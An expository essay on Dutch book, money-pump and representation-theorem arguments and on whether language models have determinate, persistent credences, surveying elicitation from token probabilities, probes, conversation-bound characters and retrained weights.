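# Dutch book and coherence arguments for agents without stable credences

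## Credences, sure-loss arguments and how a language model answers

Dutch book arguments, money-pump arguments and representation theorems belong to decision theory, the study of how beliefs and preferences should guide choice. Together they support the view that a rational agent's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability and its preferences obey the rules of expected utility theory. In a Dutch book argument, an agent whose beliefs break the rules finds a set of bets acceptable even though it loses money whatever happens. In a money-pump argument, the agent makes a series of trades and ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. Representation theorems, which don't involve losses, prove that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as an expected-utility maximizer would.

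These arguments were devised for human bettors and buyers, or idealized versions of them. Such an agent has an opinion before anyone asks for it, keeps that opinion through a series of bets, and pays every loss from the same funds. A language model computes each answer afresh from the text it receives. Whether the arguments apply to it depends on what they assume about an agent's beliefs, and those assumptions are easy to miss when the agent is a person.

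### Credences, bets and the Dutch book

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is somewhat more likely than not. Nobody can observe a credence directly, so the Dutch book tradition ties it to the price of a bet. A unit bet on rain pays $1 if it rains and nothing if it does not. A person's fair price for that bet is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell it. For example, in Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a credence of one half in heads corresponds to valuing a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents.

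A little algebra shows why price and credence should match. Let p be her credence in rain and q the price of the unit bet. If it rains she gains 1 − q, and if it stays dry she loses q. Weighting each result by her credence in it gives

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q,

which is zero exactly when q equals p. At any lower price the bet looks like a bargain to her, and at any higher price she would rather be the seller. The same relation holds for larger bets. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bet with stake S costs qS and pays S if the proposition is true, and q is the "betting quotient".

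Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.6 in no rain. She will pay 60 cents for a $1 bet on each. The two bets cost her $1.20 and exactly one of them pays out, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. Had both credences been 0.3, the bookmaker would have bought the two bets from her for a total of 60 cents, and she would have had to pay out $1. In both cases each price looks unremarkable by itself, but the two together guarantee a loss.

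The pair violates the probability axioms. These require that no credence fall below 0, that a logical truth get credence 1, and that when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds equal the sum of the credences in each. Rain and no rain exclude each other and one of them must happen, so the credences in them must add up to 1. Credences that obey the axioms are called coherent. By the Dutch book theorem, any set of betting prices that breaks the axioms allows a Dutch book.

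The idea goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose paper "Truth and Probability" (1926) remarks in passing that a person with such beliefs could have a book made against him. Ramsey did not spell the argument out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a good deal of dispute over what he meant. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti was more definite in 1937, when he identified degrees of belief with betting quotients and called them "incoherent" if they expose their owner to a sure loss. Hájek finds the term "dutch book" in print by 1955 and regards the story that it comes from canny Dutch merchants as speculation. He also notes that the terminology can confuse newcomers, because the agent in a Dutch book argument posts the odds, as a bookmaker does at a racetrack, while the "bookie" is the clever party who picks which side of each bet to take.

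### Expected utility, the money pump and representation theorems

Everything so far has been measured in dollars, but a dollar does not always matter to the same degree. Hájek mentions a person who needs $1 to catch the bus home and will gamble at poor odds for a chance of getting it. To cover such cases, decision theorists replace money with utility, a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This is written Σ p(o)u(o), where p(o) is the probability that the option leads to outcome o and u(o) is the utility of that outcome. Expected utility theory requires an agent to prefer the option with the higher expected utility.

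Preferences between lotteries give utilities a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how with an example of three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. That ordering leaves open whether she likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam. To find out, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chances until she has no preference. If she has no preference when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4. The end points are conventional, as they are for temperature scales. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4.

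Some preferences can't be represented on any scale. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes a Mr. S., whose department head offers him a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full professor to associate because the higher rank matters more to him than the small difference in salary. He prefers associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full professor because that difference in salary is large enough to outweigh rank. Each preference has a sensible reason, but together they form a cycle.

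Mr. S. then pays the department head $25 to exchange the assistant professorship for the associate one, and another $25 to become a full professor. The department head next points out that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, and offers to arrange that for a third $25. This would return Mr. S. to the job he began with, $75 poorer and ready to make the same trades again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it paying for what it could have kept for free.

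Davidson and colleagues (1955) credited Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with inspiring their story, which stops at the third offer, before any third payment. In the standard version told by economists and philosophers, the victim ends up back where he started, but poorer. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses the example of a dean who charges $20 a step, so that the victim starts and finishes as a full professor but loses $60. Gustafsson doubts that Davidson and colleagues meant to make this point. They concluded in the text that Mr. S.'s preferences cannot serve as a basis for rational choice, because whichever job he takes, there is another he prefers. The term "money pump" dates from 1965.

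Mr. S.'s preferences also show what a representation theorem is about. Suppose we tried to describe them by giving each job a number, with higher numbers for preferred jobs. Full professor would need a higher number than associate, associate a higher one than assistant, and assistant a higher one than full professor. No three numbers meet all these conditions, because the preferences form a circle. For any finite set of options, suitable numbers exist exactly when the preferences are complete (the agent can compare every pair) and transitive (if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C). This is the simplest representation theorem. The numbers it provides convey only the order of the options, as in the bare ranking of the three holidays.

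John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the stronger result that most people have in mind, in their work on game theory in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries and adds two conditions, independence and continuity, to completeness and transitivity. Independence means that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery between X and some third prize to a lottery between Y and that prize, provided the chance of the third prize is the same in both. Continuity means that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other such lottery. An agent that meets all four conditions has a utility function and always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

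That theorem takes the chances in each lottery as given. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage derived both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. For example, a person who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a coin lands heads counts as giving rain a higher probability than heads, and enough comparisons of this kind determine a numerical probability. *On rereading Savage* (2021) compares this approach with earlier ones. Ramsey and de Finetti's betting argument takes the value of money for granted and derives probabilities, von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities for granted and derive utilities, and Savage derives both from preferences. Ramsey also sketched a theorem of this last kind in the same 1926 paper. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* adds Richard Jeffrey's version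 to the list of influential ones, and notes that the versions differ both in their conditions and in the kinds of things to which they assign numbers.

### How a language model produces an answer

Engineers train a language model by adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Ordinary use after training does not change the weights, so conversations on Monday and Friday use the same weights unless the company has replaced the model in between.

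The model's input is its context: the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or notes that the surrounding software has added. Software first cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Then comes a forward pass, one run of the model's computation from the text so far to a probability distribution over the next token. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Each token becomes a long list of numbers.
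2. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation known as attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and further arithmetic transforms the result.
3. From the list at the last position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary.
4. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score z(i), its probability is exp(z(i)/T) divided by the sum of exp(z(j)/T) over all tokens j. The operator chooses T, the "temperature"; a low value concentrates the probability on the top few tokens.

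The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the end of the context, so later forward passes take it as part of their input. A reply of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred passes.

Suppose a language model is asked for the chance of rain tomorrow as a percentage. To simplify, suppose also that when it reaches the number, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the token "60", 0.3 to "70", and the rest to other numbers. If "60" is sampled, the user reads that the chance of rain is 60%. The 0.5 is the probability that the next token is "60", not the probability of rain. An experimenter could also ask whether it will rain, yes or no, and read off the probability of the token "Yes", which might be 0.6, 0.8 or any other value. Each method produces an elicited credence, meaning the probability a model gives, in words or through its output distribution,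 when asked in one particular way. Despite the name, an elicited credence may or may not report a belief.

The software that runs a language model keeps some intermediate results from one token to the next. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the numbers computed for the early part of a text stay the same when more text arrives, and the software caches them to avoid computing them again. The cache only saves computation. Deleting it and running the same weights over the same text reproduces the activations, apart from tiny rounding differences that depend on how the hardware groups its sums. Within a session, therefore, the text determines the model's state, and two sessions with the same weights and text are in the same state, regardless of how they got there.

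In the rain example, once the model has answered "60%", that answer is part of the input for any follow-up question in the same conversation. If the follow-up asks for the chance of no rain, the model will probably answer 40%. In a new conversation, the earlier answer is missing from the context unless the surrounding software saved a note of it and inserts it there. Reasoning that a model writes out before answering also affects later tokens only while the software keeps it in the text. The text does not show that the model nearly produced "70" instead of "60". One could recover that only by running the model again on the text that came before the number was drawn.

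### Three kinds of stability, and whose answers they are

A person's credence of 0.6 in rain seems to be a fact about her, like her blood type, that a question merely reveals. This view combines several claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

One assumption is determinacy, which means that the agent has a single credence in the proposition at the moment in question. The betting definition assumes this because, as Hájek acknowledges, it takes the highest price at which someone would buy a bet to be the lowest at which she would sell it. Many people would pay up to 40 cents for a bet on some obscure election but refuse to sell the same bet for less than 70. There may be nothing about them that singles out a number in between. The difficulty takes another form with a language model. A forward pass yields exact probabilities, but they are probabilities of tokens, and it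 is unclear which of them, if any, is the model's credence that, for example, it will rain.

Elicitation invariance requires a credence to stay the same however the question or bet is presented and whatever is presented alongside it. For example, a commuter who is asked on some mornings whether her train will be on time says the chance is 70%. On other mornings she is asked whether it will be late, and she says 50%. She has given these answers for years, so they are stable over time, but they depend on the question. "Late" and "not on time" are the same event, and she gives it 50% under one description and 30% under the other. If a bookmaker sells her both bets at her stated odds, each paying $1 if it wins, he collects $1.20 and pays out $1. Her answers alone don't show whether she has a single opinion about the train that one of the questions distorts, or no single opinion. For a language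 model, the wording of the question is part of the input, so rewording it always changes the computation, though not always the answer.

The commuter does have persistent credences, which last from one bet or choice to the next unless new evidence arrives. Davidson and colleagues noted that Mr. S. makes his three choices at different times, so each could come from a momentary ranking that is perfectly rational. If a preference were only a particular choice, one could never establish how a man ranks more than two alternatives. They proposed to treat preferences as dispositions that last over a period, with choices as evidence for them, and they conceded that the verdict on Mr. S. would have to be reconsidered if he had changed his mind about the full and assistant professorships after his first two choices. Gustafsson likewise holds the agent's preferences constant throughout each of his decision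 problems. In a language model, the weights persist, and so does the text while it remains in the context. If a credence also persists, it is because separate forward passes keep arriving at it.

The last issue is who holds the credences, rather than how steady they are. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the two bets on the weather, one person has a credence of 0.6 in rain and her neighbour has a credence of 0.6 in no rain. A bookmaker can sell each of them a bet at 60 cents and make a certain profit of 20 cents. Yet each neighbour may be coherent, because they merely disagree. The same credences would be incoherent only if they belonged to one subject. Stability doesn't settle whether they do, since two people can agree on every credence for a lifetime and one person can change her mind daily.

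With people, it is usually clear who the agent is, although Davidson and colleagues were already willing to ascribe preferences to firms, families and countries. With a language model, the agent could be the weights, the conversation, the character or even a single forward pass. The same weights may serve thousands of conversations at once, and a single conversation may contain lines that the model has written for two characters who disagree. If one conversation gives 60% for rain and another gives 60% for no rain, a bettor can sell each a $1 bet for 60 cents and make a sure 20 cents. Whether one agent has lost that money depends on which of these candidates counts as the agent.

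## What in a language model could count as a belief

A prompted language model computes every answer afresh, but its weights stay the same between answers, and a model that names Paris as the capital of France today will very probably do so tomorrow. Whether that amounts to a lasting belief depends on what we count as a belief. A credence might be found in the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no", the percentage it states, a pattern among its activations, the outlook of the character it is playing, or a standing tendency to answer in certain ways. Only some of these yield one definite number, and only a few outlast a conversation.

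### Credence from next-token probabilities

The most explicit proposal starts from the probabilities of tokens. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, begin with the probability that a model gives to "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?", where p is any proposition. As a credence this would be too low, because the model might also agree by saying "yeah" or "indeed". They therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, A(p), and do the same for all the ways of disagreeing, D(p). Some probability is left over for replies that do neither, such as a refusal to discuss the matter, so they take the ratio

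cr(p) = A(p) / (A(p) + D(p)).

If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to agreeing that it will rain, 0.2 to disagreeing and 0.3 to all other responses, its credence in rain is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject almost the same formula. They argue that "probably" and "unsure" express an attitude to the question just as "yes" does, and that nobody knows how to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave such replies out. In their view, "I am sure that p" is a model's comment on its own confidence. Such a comment ought to match the model's credence, so it should not help to define it. That is a fair reason, but leaving out hedged replies gives an awkward result when they dominate. If a model gives 0.95 to "probably", 0.049 to "yes" and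 0.001 to "no", counting only "yes" and "no" gives it a credence of 0.98, although it will almost always say "probably".

A credence read from a model's output probabilities also depends on the temperature, T. For a model that answers only "yes" or "no", the odds of "yes" are exp((z(yes) − z(no))/T), where z is the logit of each answer. A credence of 0.8 at T = 1, which is odds of 4 to 1, becomes 0.94 at T = 0.5 and 0.67 at T = 2. Keeling and Street think one could defend the temperature used in training, typically 1, as the natural choice, but they see no similarly natural choice of wording. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" mean the same thing, yet a model may give "yes" a different probability after each. Hofweber and colleagues fix the form of the question, but someone still has to choose a wording for the proposition p.

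The formula gives an exact number for each sentence, but not necessarily a single number for each proposition. The numbers can also be incoherent. The shares for agreeing and disagreeing with a single question always add up to 1, but a model with a credence of 0.71 in rain could have a credence of 0.5 in no rain when asked about that separately. Hofweber and colleagues keep the definition and count such incoherence against the model's rationality. Each credence belongs to one position in one text, and it may differ in another text.

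### Which models ought to be coherent

On this account, a model can have such credences without being obliged to make them coherent. Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake, unlike someone who falsely believes it. A model that has only learned to predict text has internal states whose function is to predict text, much of it false or contradictory. A picture of the world might help with that, but a false picture that predicted the text equally well would be no worse. They call such a model arational, meaning that incoherence does not make it irrational because the standard of coherence does not apply to it.

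Further training can change this. If people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness and developers adjust the weights accordingly, representing the truth becomes part of the function of the model's internal states. Hofweber and colleagues hold that coherence norms then apply. They suggest that giving the model a camera, or training it on text selected for being true, could have the same effect. They admit that human raters reward what they believe is true, which is not quite the same as rewarding truth.

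Their argument from truth to coherence uses the Brier score instead of bets. The score adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. The earlier credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whatever the weather, because one is always 0.4 away from the truth and the other 0.6 away. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 always score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that does better in all circumstances. The proof compares credences at a single time, so it requires no bookmaker and no memory of earlier bets, but it does require definite credences that belong to one subject.

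Hofweber and colleagues do not extend the obligation to changes over time. Conditionalization is a rule for responding to evidence, and they think it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. They also warn that even the norms that apply at a single time are hard to test, because a model that contradicts itself may be failing to be coherent or may have learned faithfully from contradictory text. In companion work, they trained a new model on partly synthetic data whose coherence they could control. The model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the data were, but it revised its beliefs much less well than an ideal Bayesian agent would.

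### Stated probabilities and interpretation

One could instead ask the model for a percentage and take the answer as its credence. Keeling and Street object that the answer is a random draw and another draw might have been different. Asking a hundred times would help, because if nearly all the replies fell between 93% and 97%, a credence of about 95% would be a reasonable guess. But sampling settings can make the replies more uniform than the model's own probabilities would, and Keeling and Street know of no mechanism that ensures the spread of answers reflects confidence. They conclude that credences in language models are plausible but unproven, and that even if they exist, the usual ways of measuring them might be wrong. With people, we could also judge what they believe by what they do, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when a model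 contradicts itself and takes no actions, it is not obvious which of its statements to treat as the belief.

Interpretationists avoid choosing one privileged answer. According to Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. In a comment on the pauldfr Substack, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist because they belong to the best explanation of the geological data. For a model, the data would be its behaviour. No particular internal structure is necessary, and neither is consciousness, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) emphasize in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* The approach goes back to Donald Davidson in the 1970s. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts his version, which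 uses behaviour alone, with that of David Lewis, which starts from all the physical facts and so allows internal mechanisms to count.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist idea into an experiment. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 separate outputs, three of them reports of probability and the other 13 decisions. They then tried to explain all 16 with a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's belief. For a yes-or-no decision the link was

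logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z),

where logit means the logarithm of the odds and β is positive, so that a stronger belief makes "yes" more likely. If a model's answers had little to do with one another, no value of z would predict them.

For the most capable models, predictions of answers that Smolin and Wilder had held back usually put two cases with different outcomes in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Decisions also fitted beliefs when the question was about a bet. A bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking above a credence of 1/3. The strongest model came closest to switching its decision at such points, whether the prompt described a bet, a probability threshold or the penalties for errors.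 Weaker models often required a higher probability when the prompt described a bet.

This is good evidence that capable models have something like a determinate credence in tasks of this kind, and it answers part of Keeling and Street's worry about stated percentages. It is weaker evidence of coherence, because the 16 questions in each case concerned the same event and so did not test whether credences in different propositions obey the probability axioms. An agent's choices can also be easy to predict even if its credences contain small errors that a bookmaker could exploit. For example, an agent that predictably pays 53 cents for a $1 bet on rain and 50 cents for a $1 bet on no rain is certain to lose 3 cents.

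### What a probe reads

Some accounts of belief require more than predictable behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, have a practical reason to examine a model's internals. Betting reveals a person's credences because she wants the money, but a language model cannot receive a payment and may not care about one. Researchers can, however, inspect its activations.

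Researchers usually look for beliefs in a language model with a probe, a small separate model that takes the language model's activations as input and estimates whether the sentence being processed is true. They train the probe on sentences they have already labelled true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for saying that a probe has found something like a belief. The probe's readings should be accurate on questions the language model can be expected to get right, coherent with one another, and uniform across subjects. The language model should also use what the probe detects to produce its answers.

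Accuracy alone can mislead. In earlier work the two of them took probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and tested them on negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had not found truth in general. Testing whether a model uses what a probe finds requires an intervention. In one such experiment, researchers shifted a model's activations along a direction that seemed to mark truth and checked whether its true-or-false answers got worse.

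Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes to measure how well a belief holds up beside a model's other beliefs. Suppose a model supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile than its belief about Paris. Dies and colleagues first had a probe divide probability between true, false and neither for each statement. They counted a statement as believed if "true" came out highest, and as not disbelieved if either "true" or "neither" did. The threshold was the lowest probability of "true" among the believed statements. For a believed statement P and every other statement x that the model did not disbelieve, they then gave the model the sentence "Given x, P" and probed it again. The graded stability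 of P is the share of those x for which the probability of "true" stays above the threshold.

Dies and colleagues measured the stability of beliefs in 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Beliefs about city locations were the most stable, with a typical value of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The strength of a belief alone accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. A low score can have more than one cause. In the three-valued logic that the study uses, a conditional whose first part, x, is false counts as neither true nor false, so a doubtful x can lower the score even when x has no bearing on P.

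They also calculated how much the readings for P, x and "Given x, P" would have to change to be coherent by the rules of that logic. The median adjustment per number was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for definitions, although at most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent. These distances are small enough to make the theory a useful description. They do not show that the models are safe from a Dutch book, since each comparison involves only a pair of statements and even a small gap can allow a guaranteed loss. A bookmaker also could not trade at these numbers, because they come from the probe and the model never outputs them as betting odds.

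Dies and colleagues tested whether stability was reflected in behaviour by pairing beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability. Each model judged a statement true or false and then faced three challenges from a disagreeing user. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. This direction was fairly consistent, but the effect was slight. The median differences were only 0.011 to 0.026, and the confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 cases. Stability in this sense describes how a belief fits with others, not whether it persists, so a belief could score highly and still disappear when the conversation ends.

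A probe shows that a model's activations carry information about truth that an outsider can decode, but carrying information is not enough for belief. Hofweber and colleagues observe that animal tracks in snow also carry information about the local wildlife, though snow has no beliefs. Good calibration is not enough either. When a probe is well calibrated, about 90% of the statements it scores at 0.9 are true, but this may reflect how easily the probe can separate true statements from false ones more than how confident the model is. Different probes can also give different numbers for the same activations. When Dies and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other kinds of probe, one broadly reproduced the results and the other gave weaker ones. They describe the readings as estimates of support and do not assume that there is a unique credence underneath. An intervention that changes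 the model's answers would strengthen the case that the model uses the information, but would not by itself determine which numbers between 0 and 1 to assign.

### The character and the conversation

A model can play a cautious doctor in one conversation and a flat-earther in another. The flat-earther will give a low probability that the Earth is round, but it would be odd to assign that credence to the weights. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. Goldstein similarly treats each conversation as roughly its own agent with its own beliefs. A credence of this kind can be fairly determinate while the character stays the same, and it lasts about as long as the conversation.

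The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks even this is too generous, because the transcript and the shared weights connect the steps of a conversation too weakly for anyone to persist through it. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the characters against him. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reply that attention carries far more than the words. By their count, when Llama 3 70B predicts the token after position 101, it draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. These links make the steps of a conversation look more closely connected, but rerunning the same text would restore everything they preserve.

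Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's opinion depends on the particular conversation. They had two models write five different passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the passages. Answers given after one passage also helped predict those given after another, though usually less well than answers given after the same passage did. The weights therefore supply part of the opinion, and the reasoning text supplies another part that is lost when the text is gone.

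The same character may recur across conversations. Beckmann and Butlin discuss evidence that certain directions in activation space correspond to character traits, and that training a model on insecure computer code can bring out a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. They take seriously the possibility that the believer is the model together with such a character, wherever it appears. This believer's credences would then span many conversations, provided it answers consistently across them.

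### Weights, notes and retraining

The weights fix a probability distribution over replies for every possible context. These dispositions persist until someone changes the weights, so a prompted model carries something belief-like from one conversation to the next. The dispositions are also determinate, but they cover every context and don't determine which reply counts as the model's credence. If a model behaved like the commuter with two opinions about her train, it would be disposed to answer 70% to one question and 50% to the other. To get a single credence from those answers, an observer has to choose a standard question, as Hofweber and colleagues do, or infer one number from many answers, as Smolin and Wilder do. Savage's method of deriving credences from choices is another way of making that inference.

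A model's weights hold no record of what happened after training, but saved notes can supply one. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, whose beliefs and desires take the form of English sentences, and argues that many accounts of belief would count these as real beliefs and desires. A note that reads "60% chance that the supplier delivers by Friday" is as determinate as a credence could be and can last for years. But it affects the next answer only if the software retrieves it and the model relies on it, and someone else may edit it before then.

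Retraining can move a conclusion into the weights, where it no longer depends on retrieval. Hofweber and colleagues regard this as something that happens to the model, like an outside intervention, rather than as the model revising its beliefs for a reason. They add that coherence norms still apply to the result. Herrmann and Levinstein also hesitate to require that beliefs before and after a change of weights fit together. They are more open to requiring this within a conversation, where new text can change a model's beliefs temporarily.

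### People also make up their answers

People are less coherent than the comparison so far has implied. Smolin and Wilder note that human answers also shift with the method of asking and break the probability axioms. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. In a well-known type of experiment, people choose between a bet with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a larger prize. Many choose the first but, when asked to price each bet, price the second higher. It is hard to say which bet they preferred before the experiment.

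According to sampling accounts of judgment, a person asked how likely an event is recalls a few instances and reports roughly the share in which it occurs. If she thinks of five days like today and remembers rain on three of them, she says the chance of rain is 60%. Asked later about the chance of no rain, she thinks of five other days, three of them dry, and again says 60%. Her two answers add up to 120%, although she has learned nothing about the weather in between and has not changed her mind in any ordinary sense. Before the first question she had memories of past days and a way of drawing on them, which is not so different from a language model having weights.

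This considerably weakens the contrast over determinacy and elicitation invariance. If Dutch book arguments apply only to agents with a ready-made number for every proposition, they fail for many people as well. The contrast over persistence holds up better. Once the woman has said 60%, she will often remember it and notice, without being shown a record, that a second 60% does not fit. A language model is in much the same position within a long conversation. But people forget only gradually and unreliably, whereas a bookmaker can get a model with no trace of the first bet by starting a new conversation, as long as the software has not saved a note.

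## The Dutch book for bets placed together

The classic Dutch book argument is synchronic, meaning it concerns the credences an agent holds at one time. The bookmaker makes all the bets at once, so the agent doesn't need to remember earlier ones. If any sure-loss argument applies to a language model that keeps nothing between conversations, this one should.

### The theorem and its converse

Let A be the claim that a parcel will arrive tomorrow, and suppose an agent has a credence of 0.4 in A and 0.4 in not-A. She sells a bookmaker a $1 bet on each for a total of 80 cents, and must pay $1 on whichever wins.

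| | Parcel arrives | Parcel does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on A, sold for $0.40 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Bet on not-A, sold for $0.40 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Both bets | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

If an agent's credences in a claim and its negation are a and b, and a + b is less than 1, she loses 1 − (a + b) by selling both bets. If a + b is more than 1, she loses (a + b) − 1 by buying both.

The additivity axiom covers any two claims that exclude each other. Suppose her credence is 0.3 that the parcel will arrive tomorrow morning, 0.3 that it will arrive tomorrow afternoon, and only 0.5 that it will arrive at either time. The bookmaker sells her the morning and afternoon bets for 60 cents in total and buys the either-time bet from her for 50 cents. She loses 10 cents whatever happens. If the parcel comes in the morning or afternoon, she collects $1 on the bet for that time and pays $1 on the either-time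 bet. If it comes at neither time, no bet pays. If her credence in the either-time claim were 0.7 instead, she would lose 10 cents on the reverse trades.

Hájek shows that a single bet is enough to guarantee a loss for someone who violates one of the other axioms. Someone with a credence of 0.95 in a logical truth will sell a bet on it for 95 cents and must then pay out $1. Someone with a negative credence would pay a buyer to take a bet, and might then have to pay out $1 as well. Together, the cases for all the axioms prove the Dutch book theorem.

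The theorem would give no reason to obey the axioms if agents who obeyed them also faced sure losses. Hájek compares relying on the theorem alone to pointing out that everyone who breaks some rule will eventually die, when those who keep it will die too. In 1955, John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that betting prices that obey the axioms allow no Dutch book, at least with finitely many bets.

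*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* remarks that the proof needs only expectations. Suppose the prices come from a probability function P. A unit bet on A costs P(A) and pays $1 with probability P(A), so its expected gain is zero. The expected gain on a set of bets is the sum of the expected gains on its members, so it is also zero. But a set of bets that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected gain, so no such set exists.

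### From a credence to a price

Both theorems are about prices, but the argument is meant to establish something about beliefs. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, calls the usual connection between the two Ramsey's Thesis. The thesis makes the fair price binding, so someone with a credence of 0.4 in A must buy a bet that pays $1 if A is true when it costs less than 40 cents, and refuse it when it costs more. Pettigrew assumes for simplicity that she values money linearly.

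The philosopher Brian Hedden objects that an incoherent agent has no reason to follow this rule. Suppose our agent considers selling the bet on A for x dollars. She gains x if the parcel stays away and loses 1 − x if it arrives. If she weights both results by the credences she actually has, the sale is worth

0.4x − 0.4(1 − x) = 0.8x − 0.4,

which is positive only when x is above 0.5. She should therefore turn down 40 cents. If she holds out for 50 cents on each bet, the two sales bring in the dollar she will owe, and she escapes the book while remaining incoherent. The usual calculation, p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q, hides this possibility because it gives not-A the weight 1 − p, whatever her credence in not-A may be. Hedden calls the assumption Negation Coherence, and it is part of what the argument was meant to prove.

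Pettigrew replies that for incoherent agents, maximizing expected utility can't be a strict requirement either. Suppose a man has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but also 0.2 each in rain with wind and rain without it, and 0.3 each in a dry day with wind and a dry day without it. He must choose between two £4 bets, one that wins £10 if it rains and one that wins £10 if it doesn't. The bet on rain has the higher expected utility if he calculates with just rain and no rain, but the bet against rain does if he uses the four possibilities that include wind. In another case, two people both have zero credence in no rain, but one has 0.01 in rain and the other 0.99. By Hedden's rule, both should pay up to the full prize for a bet on rain, which is hard to accept for the person with 0.01 credence in rain.

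Pettigrew suggests that an incoherent agent may follow either rule. Her credences then permit a sure loss but don't force one, and he thinks permitting it is bad enough to make them irrational. This revision is reasonable, but it makes a weaker criticism of incoherence than the original argument, which claimed that an agent's own beliefs lead her to a sure loss.

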